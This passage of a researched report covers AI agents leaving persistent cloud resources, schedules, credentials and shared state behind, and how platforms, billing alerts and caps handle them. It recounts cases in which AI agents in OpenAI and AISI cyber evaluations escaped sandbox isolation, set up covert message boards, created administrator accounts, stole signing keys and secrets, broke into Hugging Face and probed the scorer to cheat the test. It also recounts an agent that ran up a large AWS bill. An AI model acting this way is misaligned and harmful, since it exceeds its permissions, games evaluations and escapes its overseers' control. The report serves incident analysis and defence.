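Retry limits apply to each firing separately. If the scheduler can't deliver a call, AWS's *RetryPolicy* lets it retry up to 185 times or for up to 24 hours. A nightly job gets a new set of retries each night, so even months of failures don't stop the scheduler from trying again.

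Lambda has one protection on by default, against loops in which a function writes a message to the same queue that triggers it, so that each run causes another. Lambda attaches a count to the event, raises it with each run, and blocks the next run after about 16. AWS (2026) announced in August that the protection now covers all its commercial regions.

Lambda's loop detection has gaps, which AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes. Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through an unsupported service, such as the database DynamoDB, or one in which the function uses an old version of AWS's programming library. The email that warns the customer can take up to three and a half hours to arrive. The more important gap for jobs left running is that Lambda counts only the runs that follow from one original event. A job scheduled for 2 a.m. every night starts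 from a new event each time, so even after 100 nights its count is still one, far below the limit of 16.

GitHub similarly limits chains of workflows that start one another to three levels. It also disables scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without activity. That rule doesn't cover private repositories, where companies keep most of their internal code. Even in a public repository, a forgotten workflow keeps running as long as other people work on the project.

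GitHub offers an optional deadline, called stop-after, for workflows that run AI agents. GitHub's *Ephemerals* says that no new runs start after the deadline, though any run in progress may finish. Rebuilding the workflow doesn't extend the deadline unless the developer asks for that. After a set number of days, a separate maintenance workflow can also close the issues and code proposals that these agents create, unless someone has turned maintenance off.

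Claude Code's scheduling features have different defaults. A recurring task inside a session expires after seven days, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run", and it doesn't fire while the session is closed. A recurring cloud task runs even when the user's computer is off, and it has no documented expiry. The time limit therefore applies to the kind of task that would usually have ended anyway. Anthropic presents cloud tasks as the choice for lasting work, and users who want a nightly report would be annoyed if it stopped after a week. But a forgotten cloud task can do more harm than a forgotten loop in a terminal.

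Some events do stop a cloud task. If a task needs GitHub and the connection breaks, it skips its runs and turns off after 72 hours. Tasks don't run while the user's subscription is paused. The owner of a company account can switch off all members' tasks at once. A task set to run only once turns off afterwards.

ChatGPT has the broadest automatic stop of the products compared here, though its exact terms are unclear. Tasks pause if the user becomes inactive, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*, while IT Brief New Zealand reports that unattended tasks may pause after a period of inactivity. These could be different rules, since the second might pause a task whose results go unopened even if the user is on ChatGPT every day. ChatGPT also runs a task at most once an hour and limits each user to between 3 and 15 active tasks, depending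 on the plan, which gives users who reach the limit a reason to delete old ones.

A broken connection, an absent user or a rapid loop triggers most of the conditions that are on by default. A job that runs nightly without errors, in an account that people still use, can avoid triggering any of them without anyone intending it to.

### Fixed code and agent loops

The nightly report job runs the same code on new sales figures each time, so an engineer who reads the code can tell what later runs will do, as long as nobody edits it. A scheduled agent loop can do different things each time, even with the same prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of an agent that takes the top bug from a team's task list at 2 a.m. every night, tries to fix it and drafts a code change for review. On Monday the agent might correct a date format, and on Tuesday it might install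 a new library and rewrite a database query.

A review at the start is therefore less useful for an agent loop than for fixed code. With fixed code, the code and the role both limit the job, so a permission that the code never uses does little harm. An agent loop might use any available permission on any night, depending on what it reads. AWS offers a tool that drafts a policy containing only the permissions a role has used in the past. This works well for the report job, but a month of the bug-fixing agent's logs may not include the permission it will need for the next bug. The operator then has to choose between a role that is too tight and one that is too broad.

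When a scheduled job runs at 2 a.m., normally nobody is watching to approve the agent's actions. Cloud tasks on Anthropic's machines usually run in a mode where a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. After repeated blocks, the run stops and waits for a person. Anthropic also treats the saved prompt as an assignment but not as live approval, so a prompt written in March doesn't count as the user's consent to a particular action in June. This addresses part of Zhu and Cai's concern about permissions that outlast the conversation in which someone gave them.

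Text that arrives with a web request is trusted even less, because anyone with the task's token can send it. Claude Code labels this text as untrusted data, and the agent is told to ignore instructions in it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. Someone with a leaked token can therefore start the task but shouldn't be able to rewrite it. This protection depends on the model respecting the label, so it is weaker than withholding permissions from the agent.

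A scheduled agent may also be able to create resources that outlast it. Claude Code disables its scheduling command inside cloud sessions, which blocks the most direct way for one task to schedule another. But the default network settings allow connections to cloud providers. If the user has given the task a cloud credential with broad permissions, each run could create more keys and schedules there, which is relevant to self-replication.

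### "Check this every Tuesday"

Few people who ask for a weekly check think of it as creating infrastructure. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a reminder every Tuesday to check an integration (a link between two software systems). The agent creates the schedule, confirms it and ends the session. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company has retired the integration, but the job still runs. The post doesn't measure how often this happens, but each step follows from the defaults described above.

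On AWS, the schedule has no end date unless the agent set one. In a private GitHub repository, the workflow keeps running under the name of someone who may have left the organisation. A Claude Code cloud task belongs to the user's personal account and isn't shared with teammates, so whoever inherits the work won't find it in their own list. The task keeps running after the user changes teams because their account and GitHub connection still work. ChatGPT might pause a task like this, depending on what counts as inactivity. These systems can detect a closed account or a failed connection, but not whether the integration still matters.

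Errors may not alert anyone to the job either. The post describes jobs that write to an archived chat channel or use a replaced key. Their error messages go to a log that nobody reads. Claude Code's run history could also hide failures, because it marks a run as succeeded if the session ended normally, even if the network blocked the agent's requests or the agent couldn't do the work. Anthropic advises users to read the transcript to find out what happened, but a user who has forgotten the task won't do that.

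The post argues that having the agent ask when the check should stop won't help much, because people who want something weekly expect it to stay useful and will say to leave it running. That seems right for an open question, but a default end date doesn't require the user to predict when the check will stop being useful. The right length is hard to choose, though. Under Claude Code's seven-day rule, a weekly Tuesday check set up on a Thursday would run the following Tuesday and once more as it expired two days later. Anyone who wanted it for longer would have to recreate it every week or move it to a cloud task, which has no default end date.

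## Running services and what they keep consuming

The nightly report job runs for two minutes a day. Suppose the developer also wanted a web page where colleagues could look up the sales figures, and the agent rented an AWS machine to host it. That machine runs all day whether or not anyone opens the page, and AWS charges for it until someone shuts it down.

Several other resources keep running even when nothing is calling them. A managed database runs on machines that the provider operates and sets aside for the customer. A model-serving endpoint keeps an AI model loaded to answer requests immediately. A load balancer gives a service a single address and spreads incoming requests over several machines. An agent can also put an app on another company's hosting platform, and then an operator who lists everything in the AWS account won't find it.

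People unfamiliar with these services may not expect them to cost money while idle. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Unexpected Vertex AI charges (£900+)*, a new customer described a bill of about £925 for March 2026. Nearly half came from Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, and the customer hadn't realised that endpoints and background jobs there could cost money without active use. The customer was guessing at the cause, and the post doesn't mention an agent.

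One request can create several of these resources. AWS CloudFormation reads a template file describing a set of resources and creates them together as a "stack". The sample template in AWS's *Create a scaled and load-balanced application* creates one or more machines, a load balancer and a controller called an Auto Scaling group.

### Why deleted machines come back

A controller is a service that keeps a declared number of machines or containers running and replaces any that are removed. It works in a loop:

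1. Someone declares how many machines they want, say two, and what a new one should look like.
2. The controller counts the healthy machines.
3. If there are fewer than two, it orders more. If there are more than two, it removes the extra ones.
4. It goes back to step 2, and continues for as long as the declaration exists.

Suppose an operator finds two unfamiliar machines and deletes both. At its next count, the controller detects none and creates two more within minutes. The new machines have different IDs, so a search for the old IDs finds nothing and the clean-up seems to have worked. The controller will keep replacing deleted machines until the operator sets the declared number to zero or deletes the controller.

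The controller treats a deliberate deletion like a crash and replaces the machine. Most customers want failed machines replaced automatically, for example when one behind a shop's website crashes overnight. But the controller also replaces machines serving a web page that nobody needs any more. If the declaration gives the machines a role, each replacement gets new temporary credentials, so revoking the old machine's credentials doesn't cut off the new one.

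One controller can manage another. In Kubernetes, a Deployment maintains a controller called a ReplicaSet, which maintains the containers. If an operator deletes a container, the ReplicaSet replaces it, and if the operator deletes the ReplicaSet, the Deployment creates another.

The declaration may be stored outside the cloud account. In AWS's workshop exercise *Disconnect and Teardown EKS*, a component of a Kubernetes cluster has created a load balancer. To remove the load balancer, participants edit a file in a code repository to list the component as not installed, then wait for an automated deployment to uninstall the component. The load balancer has a label with the cluster's name, which would help an operator who found it in the AWS console, but the label contains no reference to the file.

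Conversely, machines can outlive the software that manages them. Bamboo, Atlassian's program for building and testing code, can rent machines from AWS as it needs them. Atlassian's *Shutting down an elastic instance* warns that restarting the Bamboo server without first shutting these machines down will "orphan" them. Bamboo then no longer manages them, but AWS charges for them as long as they run.

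### Sandbox limits and account quotas

Vercel rents out sandboxes for running agents' code. The company says a sandbox on its free plan can have up to four vCPUs (virtual processors) and 8 GB of memory, and that a session lasts at most 45 minutes. These limits apply only to the sandbox. Ordering a machine from AWS takes one short web request, which uses almost none of the sandbox's allowance. The new machine counts against the AWS account's quota, and the sandbox's timer doesn't stop it.

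The difference in scale is large. A sandbox that uses all four vCPUs for the full 45 minutes gets 3 vCPU-hours, while a machine with eight vCPUs that runs for 30 days gets 5,760:

$$4 \times 0.75 = 3 \qquad\qquad 8 \times 24 \times 30 = 5{,}760 \qquad\qquad \frac{5{,}760}{3} = 1{,}920$$

To get as much computing time inside the sandbox, the agent would need 1,920 full sessions, which would take 60 days back to back. These figures measure available capacity. A forgotten machine may use hardly any of that capacity, but the provider usually charges for it.

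The cost of a frequent scheduled job can depend much more on the services it calls than on the computing time it uses. A job that runs every minute for 30 days runs 43,200 times. If each run takes two seconds on one vCPU, the total is only 24 vCPU-hours, less than half a percent of what the idle machine gets. But if each run also makes a five-cent call to a language model, the calls cost $2,160.

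Account quotas mostly limit how much a customer can use at once. AWS, for example, limits the number of vCPUs that an account's ordinary machines can use at the same time in each region. An account with a quota of 64 vCPUs could run eight 8-vCPU machines indefinitely, adding 64 vCPU-hours of use every hour until someone intervenes.

Sandbox providers have similar quotas. E2B has listed a limit of 100 sandboxes running at once on its paid plan, and Vercel allows 10,000. Vercel also limits a paid session to 24 hours, but the limit resets whenever a sandbox stops and resumes, so Vercel describes a persistent sandbox's total lifetime as "effectively unbounded". Its free plan includes five hours of active processor time a month, and a customer who goes over the allowance can't create more sandboxes until the next cycle. On the paid plans, Vercel charges for the extra use.

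Supercomputer centres have long limited both the size and duration of jobs, whereas an ordinary order for a cloud machine specifies its size but no end time. *Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent submit jobs to several supercomputers and then go inactive or exit while they run. In two tests, the jobs ran for 37 and 84 minutes before the system woke the agent, with no model calls to check on progress. These jobs outlast the agent's activity by design, but each request includes a range for the running time. Before submitting a job, the system also checks that the job's predicted cost fits within the credit the user has allowed for that site.

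### What an idle machine costs

E2B has listed a price of about $0.05 per vCPU-hour, which comes to about $0.40 an hour for an eight-vCPU machine, or $290 over 30 days. Vercel charges separately for memory and for the time processors are busy. At its September 2026 rates for its default region, eight vCPUs with 16 GB of memory would cost about $250 over 30 days if the processors were busy 1% of the time, nearly all of it for memory. A 45-minute session with four vCPUs costs about 17 cents at Vercel's paid rates if the processors are busy 10% of the time. These are sandbox prices, and AWS, Google and Microsoft charge different amounts depending on the region and type of machine, so $250 to $290 is only a rough guide.

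Servers with GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, cost far more than small web servers. Rojas (2026) reports in *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000* that an idle AWS server with Nvidia's H100 chips costs nearly $4,000 over a long weekend. If a long weekend is 72 hours, that is about $55 an hour, or nearly $40,000 over 30 days. An agent asked to try out a model could leave one of these servers running as easily as a small web server.

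Idle spending was common before agents had cloud accounts. *Why cloud bills can grow faster than companies expect* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a 2026 Flexera survey in which 753 technical staff and executives estimated that 29% of their spending on cloud infrastructure and platforms was wasted. Nobody audited their accounts, and Flexera benefits from a high number because it sells tools for managing technology spending. Still, if the true share is anywhere near 29%, a service that an agent left running at $290 a month would be hard to pick out from the rest of a large company's waste.

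### Bills that agents have run up

The most detailed report of an agent running up a cloud bill comes from May 2026. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running internet infrastructure. The agent ordered five machines with 48 vCPUs each, along with load balancers and Lambda functions, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It then applied its CloudFormation template repeatedly, duplicating the whole stack. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. People in the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

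At $0.05 per vCPU-hour, the original five machines would have cost about $290 for the day, so most of the bill probably came from the duplicates and from other charges such as network traffic. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, the network engineer Lan Tian (2026) recounts that the agent had also told the DN42 community its AWS key would expire the following week. The expiry would have ended the agent's access through that key, but AWS would have kept running the machines and charging for them. This is a single anecdote, and the figures depend on Lan Tian's account and on what the operator said about the bill.

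A limit on the agent's spending on model calls would not have applied to this bill. Kelly, writing on the blog of the vendor Waxell, points out that such limits count calls to the model's provider, while the DN42 bill was for machines the agent ordered from AWS. Such a limit could even make things worse if it stopped an agent between ordering machines and removing them.

Other reports offer less evidence. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't asked for. The article doesn't mention a bill, and Solo.io uses the story to explain why it built a product for monitoring agents. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a failed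 deployment of Claude cost Amazon $1.8 million and that nobody noticed for nearly five months, but it isn't clear that anything was left running after its work was finished. None of these stories can show how often agents leave paid resources behind.

### How late the billing data is

An operator who relies on the bill to find leftovers has to wait for the provider to process it. The delays differ between the three main providers:

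| Provider | When cost data arrives | When the provider checks a budget |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | At least once a day | Up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart |
| Microsoft Azure | Typically within 8–24 hours | Every 24 hours, with an email within about an hour |
| Google Cloud | Typically within a day, sometimes later | As cost data arrives |

AWS also offers daily budgets, which compare the previous day's spending with a fixed amount. AWS says they use the previous day because its data refreshes too rarely to catch overspending on the same day. Companies that view their costs through another firm's software can wait longer. In Broadcom's cost tool CloudHealth, the most recent full day of AWS costs is two days old, according to the company's *AWS cost data 48 hours behind*. On Azure, the owner of a new subscription may have to wait up to 48 hours before creating a budget.

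How much an agent's leftovers can cost before the first alert depends on this delay and on how fast they spend. If the alert threshold is $B$ dollars, the resources cost $r$ dollars an hour and the alert arrives $D$ hours after spending passes the threshold, the total spent by then is:

$$S = B + rD$$

For Azure, the longest typical delays are 24 hours for the data to arrive, 24 hours until the next check and one hour for the email, so $D$ is 49 hours. AWS doesn't give a maximum, but InfoQ reports that AWS cost data can lag by up to 24 hours. Adding 12 hours, the longest typical gap between budget updates, makes $D$ 36 hours. The table assumes an alert threshold of $100, no other spending in the account and a constant hourly cost. The last row spreads the DN42 bill evenly over 24 hours.

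| What is running | Cost per hour | Spent by the first alert, 36-hour delay | Spent by the first alert, 49-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-vCPU machine | $0.40 | $114 | $120 |
| One H100 server | $55 | $2,080 | $2,795 |
| Resources costing as much as the DN42 agent's | $272 | About $9,900 | About $13,400 |

The delay hardly matters for the small machine, which takes more than ten days to spend its first $100 and spends at most $20 more before the late alert arrives. The H100 server passes $100 in less than two hours, so almost all of its cost by the time of the alert builds up during the delay. The DN42 operator's card was charged before an alert with either of these delays would have arrived.

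AWS and Microsoft can also send an alert when they forecast that spending will pass the threshold. This helps with a machine that costs the same every day, because the forecast may pass a $100 threshold well before the actual spending does. It helps less with a sudden burst of spending, since the forecast depends on the same late data.

AWS logs a request to create a machine within minutes, much sooner than the charge shows up on a bill, and InfoQ recommends setting alerts on those logs. It also cites advice from the AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt to block agents from creating expensive types of machine. This reduces $r$ in the formula, which limits the damage from a burst like the one on DN42, but a small machine that the agent is allowed to create can still run for years.

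### Budget alerts and spending caps

By default, a cloud budget only sends messages and does not limit spending. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Azure budgets states: "Resources aren't affected, and your consumption isn't stopped." If the email arrives on a Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, an H100 server left running costs more than $3,000 in the meantime.

Customers can attach automatic actions to a budget. In an AWS example, a policy prevents the account's users from ordering more resources once spending reaches 80% of the budget. This would stop an agent from creating another stack, but wouldn't shut down the machines it had already created. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes how a budget can notify a program that turns off billing for a whole project. Even then, charges for earlier use may still arrive after everything has stopped,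 and customers should set the budget below what they can afford, according to Google documentation quoted in a reply in the forum thread *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis*.

Google Cloud (2026) introduced a preview of spending caps in July. A cap pauses a service when its estimated cost exceeds the budget. Google uses estimates because they are available sooner than final figures. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, the platform formerly called Vertex AI, and two services that run customers' code on request. Each cap covers one service in one project, so a customer who uses all four in ten projects would need 40 caps.

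These caps would stop a runaway job but not most of the standing services that an agent might leave behind. Google doesn't pause persistent resources such as machines and storage, which stay active and keep costing money. The cap also resets automatically each month. If a forgotten job reaches its cap on 20 June, Google blocks new runs only until 1 July, when the job can spend the full amount again. If someone lifts the cap by hand in June to get another job working, the cap won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount.

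Alerts and caps both depend on a leftover costing enough to stand out. A forgotten machine that costs $290 a month multiplies a $15 monthly bill by about 20, and the owner will probably look into it. The same machine adds only 0.6% to a $50,000 bill, which may be less than the normal monthly variation. The nightly report costs so little that it might never trigger an alert in either account.

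## What recorded incidents show

A budget alert would have missed most of what OpenAI's agents left behind in the summer of 2026, because accounts, tokens and short notes cost almost nothing to keep. The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, dates many events to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers part of the same period. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

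In July, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents came from many runs, each in its own container, and OpenAI meant to keep the containers isolated from one another. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents being tested were taking ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability.

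### The server that every sandbox could reach

The containers got their software packages from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Many containers used the same credential. Destroying a container deleted its files, but not what its agent had written to Artifactory.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed for its task. It left a note on Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. One of its teams saw some of this activity around 26 May, but the board lasted until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, 54 days after the first post.

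The note mattered because later agents could still read it after the writer's container was gone, even though a note can't run anything or log in anywhere itself. Agents soon used the board to pass on credentials, commands and results as well as requests.

### Proxy apps and administrator accounts

On 26 May, agents in unrelated research used someone else's account to put a small web app on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service. The app was a proxy, which fetches web pages for whoever calls it. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents deployed it at 20:49 UTC and used it for a Google search five minutes later. At 21:08 they deployed a second proxy through the first, under another person's account.

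Both apps ran on Hugging Face's machines, not in the agents' containers. OpenAI doesn't say who first noticed the apps or when they stopped working. They could have lasted for hours or months. OpenAI has no evidence that they played a part in the July break-in.

A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. On 26 June they created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37. (The main text of OpenAI's report mentions only one, but the timeline lists both.) Like the access key in the nightly-report example, such an account can keep working after the credential used to create it stops working. The agents also installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server.

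OpenAI came close to finding the accounts the next day, 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual network scanning and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Responders found the accounts only because the agents were so active that Artifactory went down late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, they discovered an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories, the plug-ins and changed settings. They took the server offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By then the accounts were almost nine days old, and less active agents might have kept them for longer.

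### A new server and a new message board

OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online early on 6 July. The company told the outside investigators that the switch had erased every message. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents had set up another message board on the new server.

The research model's training may be part of the explanation. The model was in training while the first board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. If so, wiping the server could not have undone that effect. However, Wijk and colleagues read the transcript of the agent that started the main board in July, and that agent appears to have worked out the idea for itself after noticing other agents' activity on the server.

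Once an agent posted a credential on the board, the credential no longer depended on that agent's sandbox. On 10 July an agent posted 14 working credentials for Hugging Face users. The next day a credential for Hugging Face's own production systems appeared on the board, and an agent in a separate run used it. These credentials were useful until Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. One of the remaining agents then posted there that its token was invalid.

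Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the agents as OpenAI's, describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes with control channels on public services. According to OpenAI's report, one of these channels used a script that agents had left on Hugging Face's machines. The script checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. One agent could write an instruction and another could collect the result. On the evening of 11 July, an agent in a separate run read four result files without connecting to the machines that had produced them. Hugging Face removed the agents' foothold and rebuilt the affected machines.

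Agents left other things behind in the same week, including Artifactory access tokens that they obtained on 9 July. The tokens were valid for a year and belonged to no named user. OpenAI doesn't say when it revoked them, but it blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory on 20 July, so the agents could probably use them for about 11 days.

Also from 9 July, agents stored files, credentials and programs in an outside account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1. They placed their own container image on Artifactory under the name of a trusted one. Like an event trigger, it would have run the next time an evaluation started a container from the trusted name, but OpenAI found no evidence that any evaluation did.

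### 19 July: administrator access from old files

On 13 July, agents obtained the key Artifactory used to sign its administrator tokens. Anyone with a copy of such a key can make new tokens, as with a Google service account key. The agents' activity left the key in Artifactory's cache, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for making tokens. Anyone who could reach the server could read those parts of the cache without logging in. Activity on the message board fell sharply by the end of that day.

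Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation run found the files. These agents used a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but with different post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI points out that they "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target".

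Even if OpenAI had stopped every suspicious program on the server and deleted every suspicious account on 18 July, the agents could have regained access the next day, because they needed only the files and a server that trusted the key. Deleting the files would have helped, but agents had also sent a copy of the key to an outside site. Replacing the signing key would have made every copy useless at once. OpenAI didn't do this because it didn't yet know that agents had copied the key.

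OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents were looking for such files, found them by chance or followed a note on the board. It also gives no evidence that the earlier agents had stored the files for a successor. The key material may simply have been forgotten, like the old API token that the coding agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file. OpenAI is the only source for that day's events, because they fell outside the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

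Agents got much further into OpenAI's systems that afternoon. They took control of a Kubernetes cluster and created pods (groups of containers that run together) there. They also read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores its credentials, including some that belonged to its security monitoring tool. A copy of any of these secrets would have kept working until OpenAI replaced the original.

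Agents used credentials from the same run to create internet-facing load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. These may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure to outside traffic. OpenAI does not say when the agents created the load balancers or when it removed them. On 20 July it added controls to prevent anyone from creating more.

According to the timeline, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual calls to identity services. An agent created an administrator account at 16:48, while responders were still investigating. They began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 and deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning. The account had existed for just over eight hours, including more than seven after the shutdown began.

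### The clean-up of 20 July

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for the message board. These numbers are much larger than the timeline would suggest. The timeline gives creation times for only three administrator accounts, and two of those were on the server that OpenAI had taken offline two weeks earlier, so at least 21 of the 22 removed accounts have no published creation time.

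The timeline records the deletion of agent-created pods and volumes at 17:11 on 19 July, before responders began to stop the runs, but doesn't identify who deleted them. Responders still had to terminate six pods hours later.

OpenAI also reinstalled the machines that it knew agents had compromised and started to rebuild the whole cluster, its database and its storage. A rebuild can remove leftovers that nobody has listed, but not files at another company, so OpenAI had to preserve and remove the files at Organization 1 separately.

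Responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files on 20 July and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Until then, OpenAI hadn't known that its agents were responsible for that break-in.

The following table lists the main leftovers. OpenAI doesn't publish when it destroyed each container, so the last column gives each leftover's total lifetime, which is longer than the time it outlasted its container.

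| Leftover | Created | How it ended | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message board | 12 May | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July | 54 days |
| Two proxy apps on Hugging Face | 26 May | Not reported | Unknown |
| Two administrator accounts | 26 June | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July | About 9 days |
| Second message board | 8 July | OpenAI disabled its repositories on 20 July | About 12 days |
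| One-year access tokens | 9 July | OpenAI cut the sandboxes off from the server on 20 July | About 11 days of likely use |
| Files at Organization 1 | 9 July | OpenAI had them removed after the alert of 19 July | At least 10 days |
| Copied signing key | 13 July | OpenAI began to rebuild the systems on 20 July | At least 6 days |
| Administrator account | 19 July | Responders deleted it on 20 July | 8 hours |
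| Internet-facing load balancers | 19 July | Not reported | Unknown |

OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it was still running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic.

### What METR and Redwood found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. The agreed study period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. They worked with about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

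Wijk and colleagues found that work on the board outlasted the agents that began it. About ten hours after the first message, the agent that had started the board met a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. It posted its notes in a file for the new agent, which later directed hundreds of others. After 13 July, another group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages cryptographically. The researchers didn't investigate that group because it was active outside the period they studied.

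The board also preserved an agent's messages when its container failed. Some containers reset mid-run, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory. One agent noticed messages it had written but couldn't remember sending, and others appear to have kept backups of their notes on the board.

A few agents left scripts running in their containers to find out how an automated scorer worked. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, but its container stayed up while the scorer checked the result. During that time, the scripts watched for the scorer and posted what they detected to the board. On 11 July, one script posted the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agent that left it could not use this information because its run had ended, but other agents used it in later attempts.

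Such a script has an excess lifetime of zero, because it ran before teardown and would have ended with the container. But it outlived the agent loop, so an operator who treated the agent's final answer as the end of the session would have missed it. It isn't clear how many of these scripts worked. Wijk and colleagues found 351 messages that matched the pattern, but they expect most were false positives, such as scripts that agents set off by accident.

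In one more possible case, a background process posted a message about three and a half hours after the last entry in its agent's transcript. Wijk and colleagues think the agent was probably still running and that the end of its transcript is missing, but they can't rule out that the container kept running after the agent had exited.

The researchers ran twelve systematic searches of the transcripts for behaviours such as deceiving humans and helping other agents, but none for programs that outlasted a run, so there may be more cases than they describe. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch.

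OpenAI could redact non-public information from the findings, but Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims, so the two accounts support each other only where they cover the same events.

### Shared state, reusable secrets and motive

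At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, probably because something outside had ended their runs. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The attack slowed considerably but continued without them. The remaining agents still had the board and the credentials, and they copied source code from Hugging Face on 13 July. Hugging Face locked them out later that day.

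Some long-running programs mattered, such as the script on Hugging Face's machines and the plug-ins on the first Artifactory server. But much of what persisted was notes, files and other shared state, along with secrets that anyone with a copy could use. The agents of 19 July could continue the work of earlier ones without any program surviving in between and without running the same model.

The agents said their motive was to pass the evaluation. Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents looked for ways to cheat the scorer instead. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

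Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label why 100 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour with the most new participants. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers didn't have time to check the labels closely. They don't list staying in operation as a reason, but none of their searches looked for it specifically.

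The agents' behaviour is also evidence against a wish to survive. Several risked or ended their own runs in experiments that could benefit only other agents. One with a large budget left hesitated because stopping early would forfeit its chance at its own task, but other agents persuaded it to go ahead. Another model might still preserve itself deliberately, but these agents left lasting access behind without any stated aim of doing so.

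### Accounts left for other agents in a UK test

In a smaller case the same month, an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) left things for others on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

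One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. When AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, it stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The material on GitHub stayed there until AISI removed it with GitHub's help, before publishing its report.

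GPT-5.6 Sol took both actions in a single run, which OpenAI (2026) describes in more detail. The model reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public, which resembles the events of 19 July, except that here the two agents came from different companies. The model also registered accounts with outside companies that provide internet addressing and tunnelling services. OpenAI doesn't say what happened to those accounts.

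In the same run, the model made a server reachable from the internet. The server ran inside the evaluation environment, and the evaluators removed the set-up when the evaluation ended. The outside accounts were not tied to the evaluation in this way.

AISI warns that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But the test shows that leftovers can be reused within days even when the agents share no internal server, because a public website served the same purpose.

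### Dormant agents in companies

Outside the laboratories, companies may fail to remove the agent itself. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an October survey by the security company Arrakis Security, which covered thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days.

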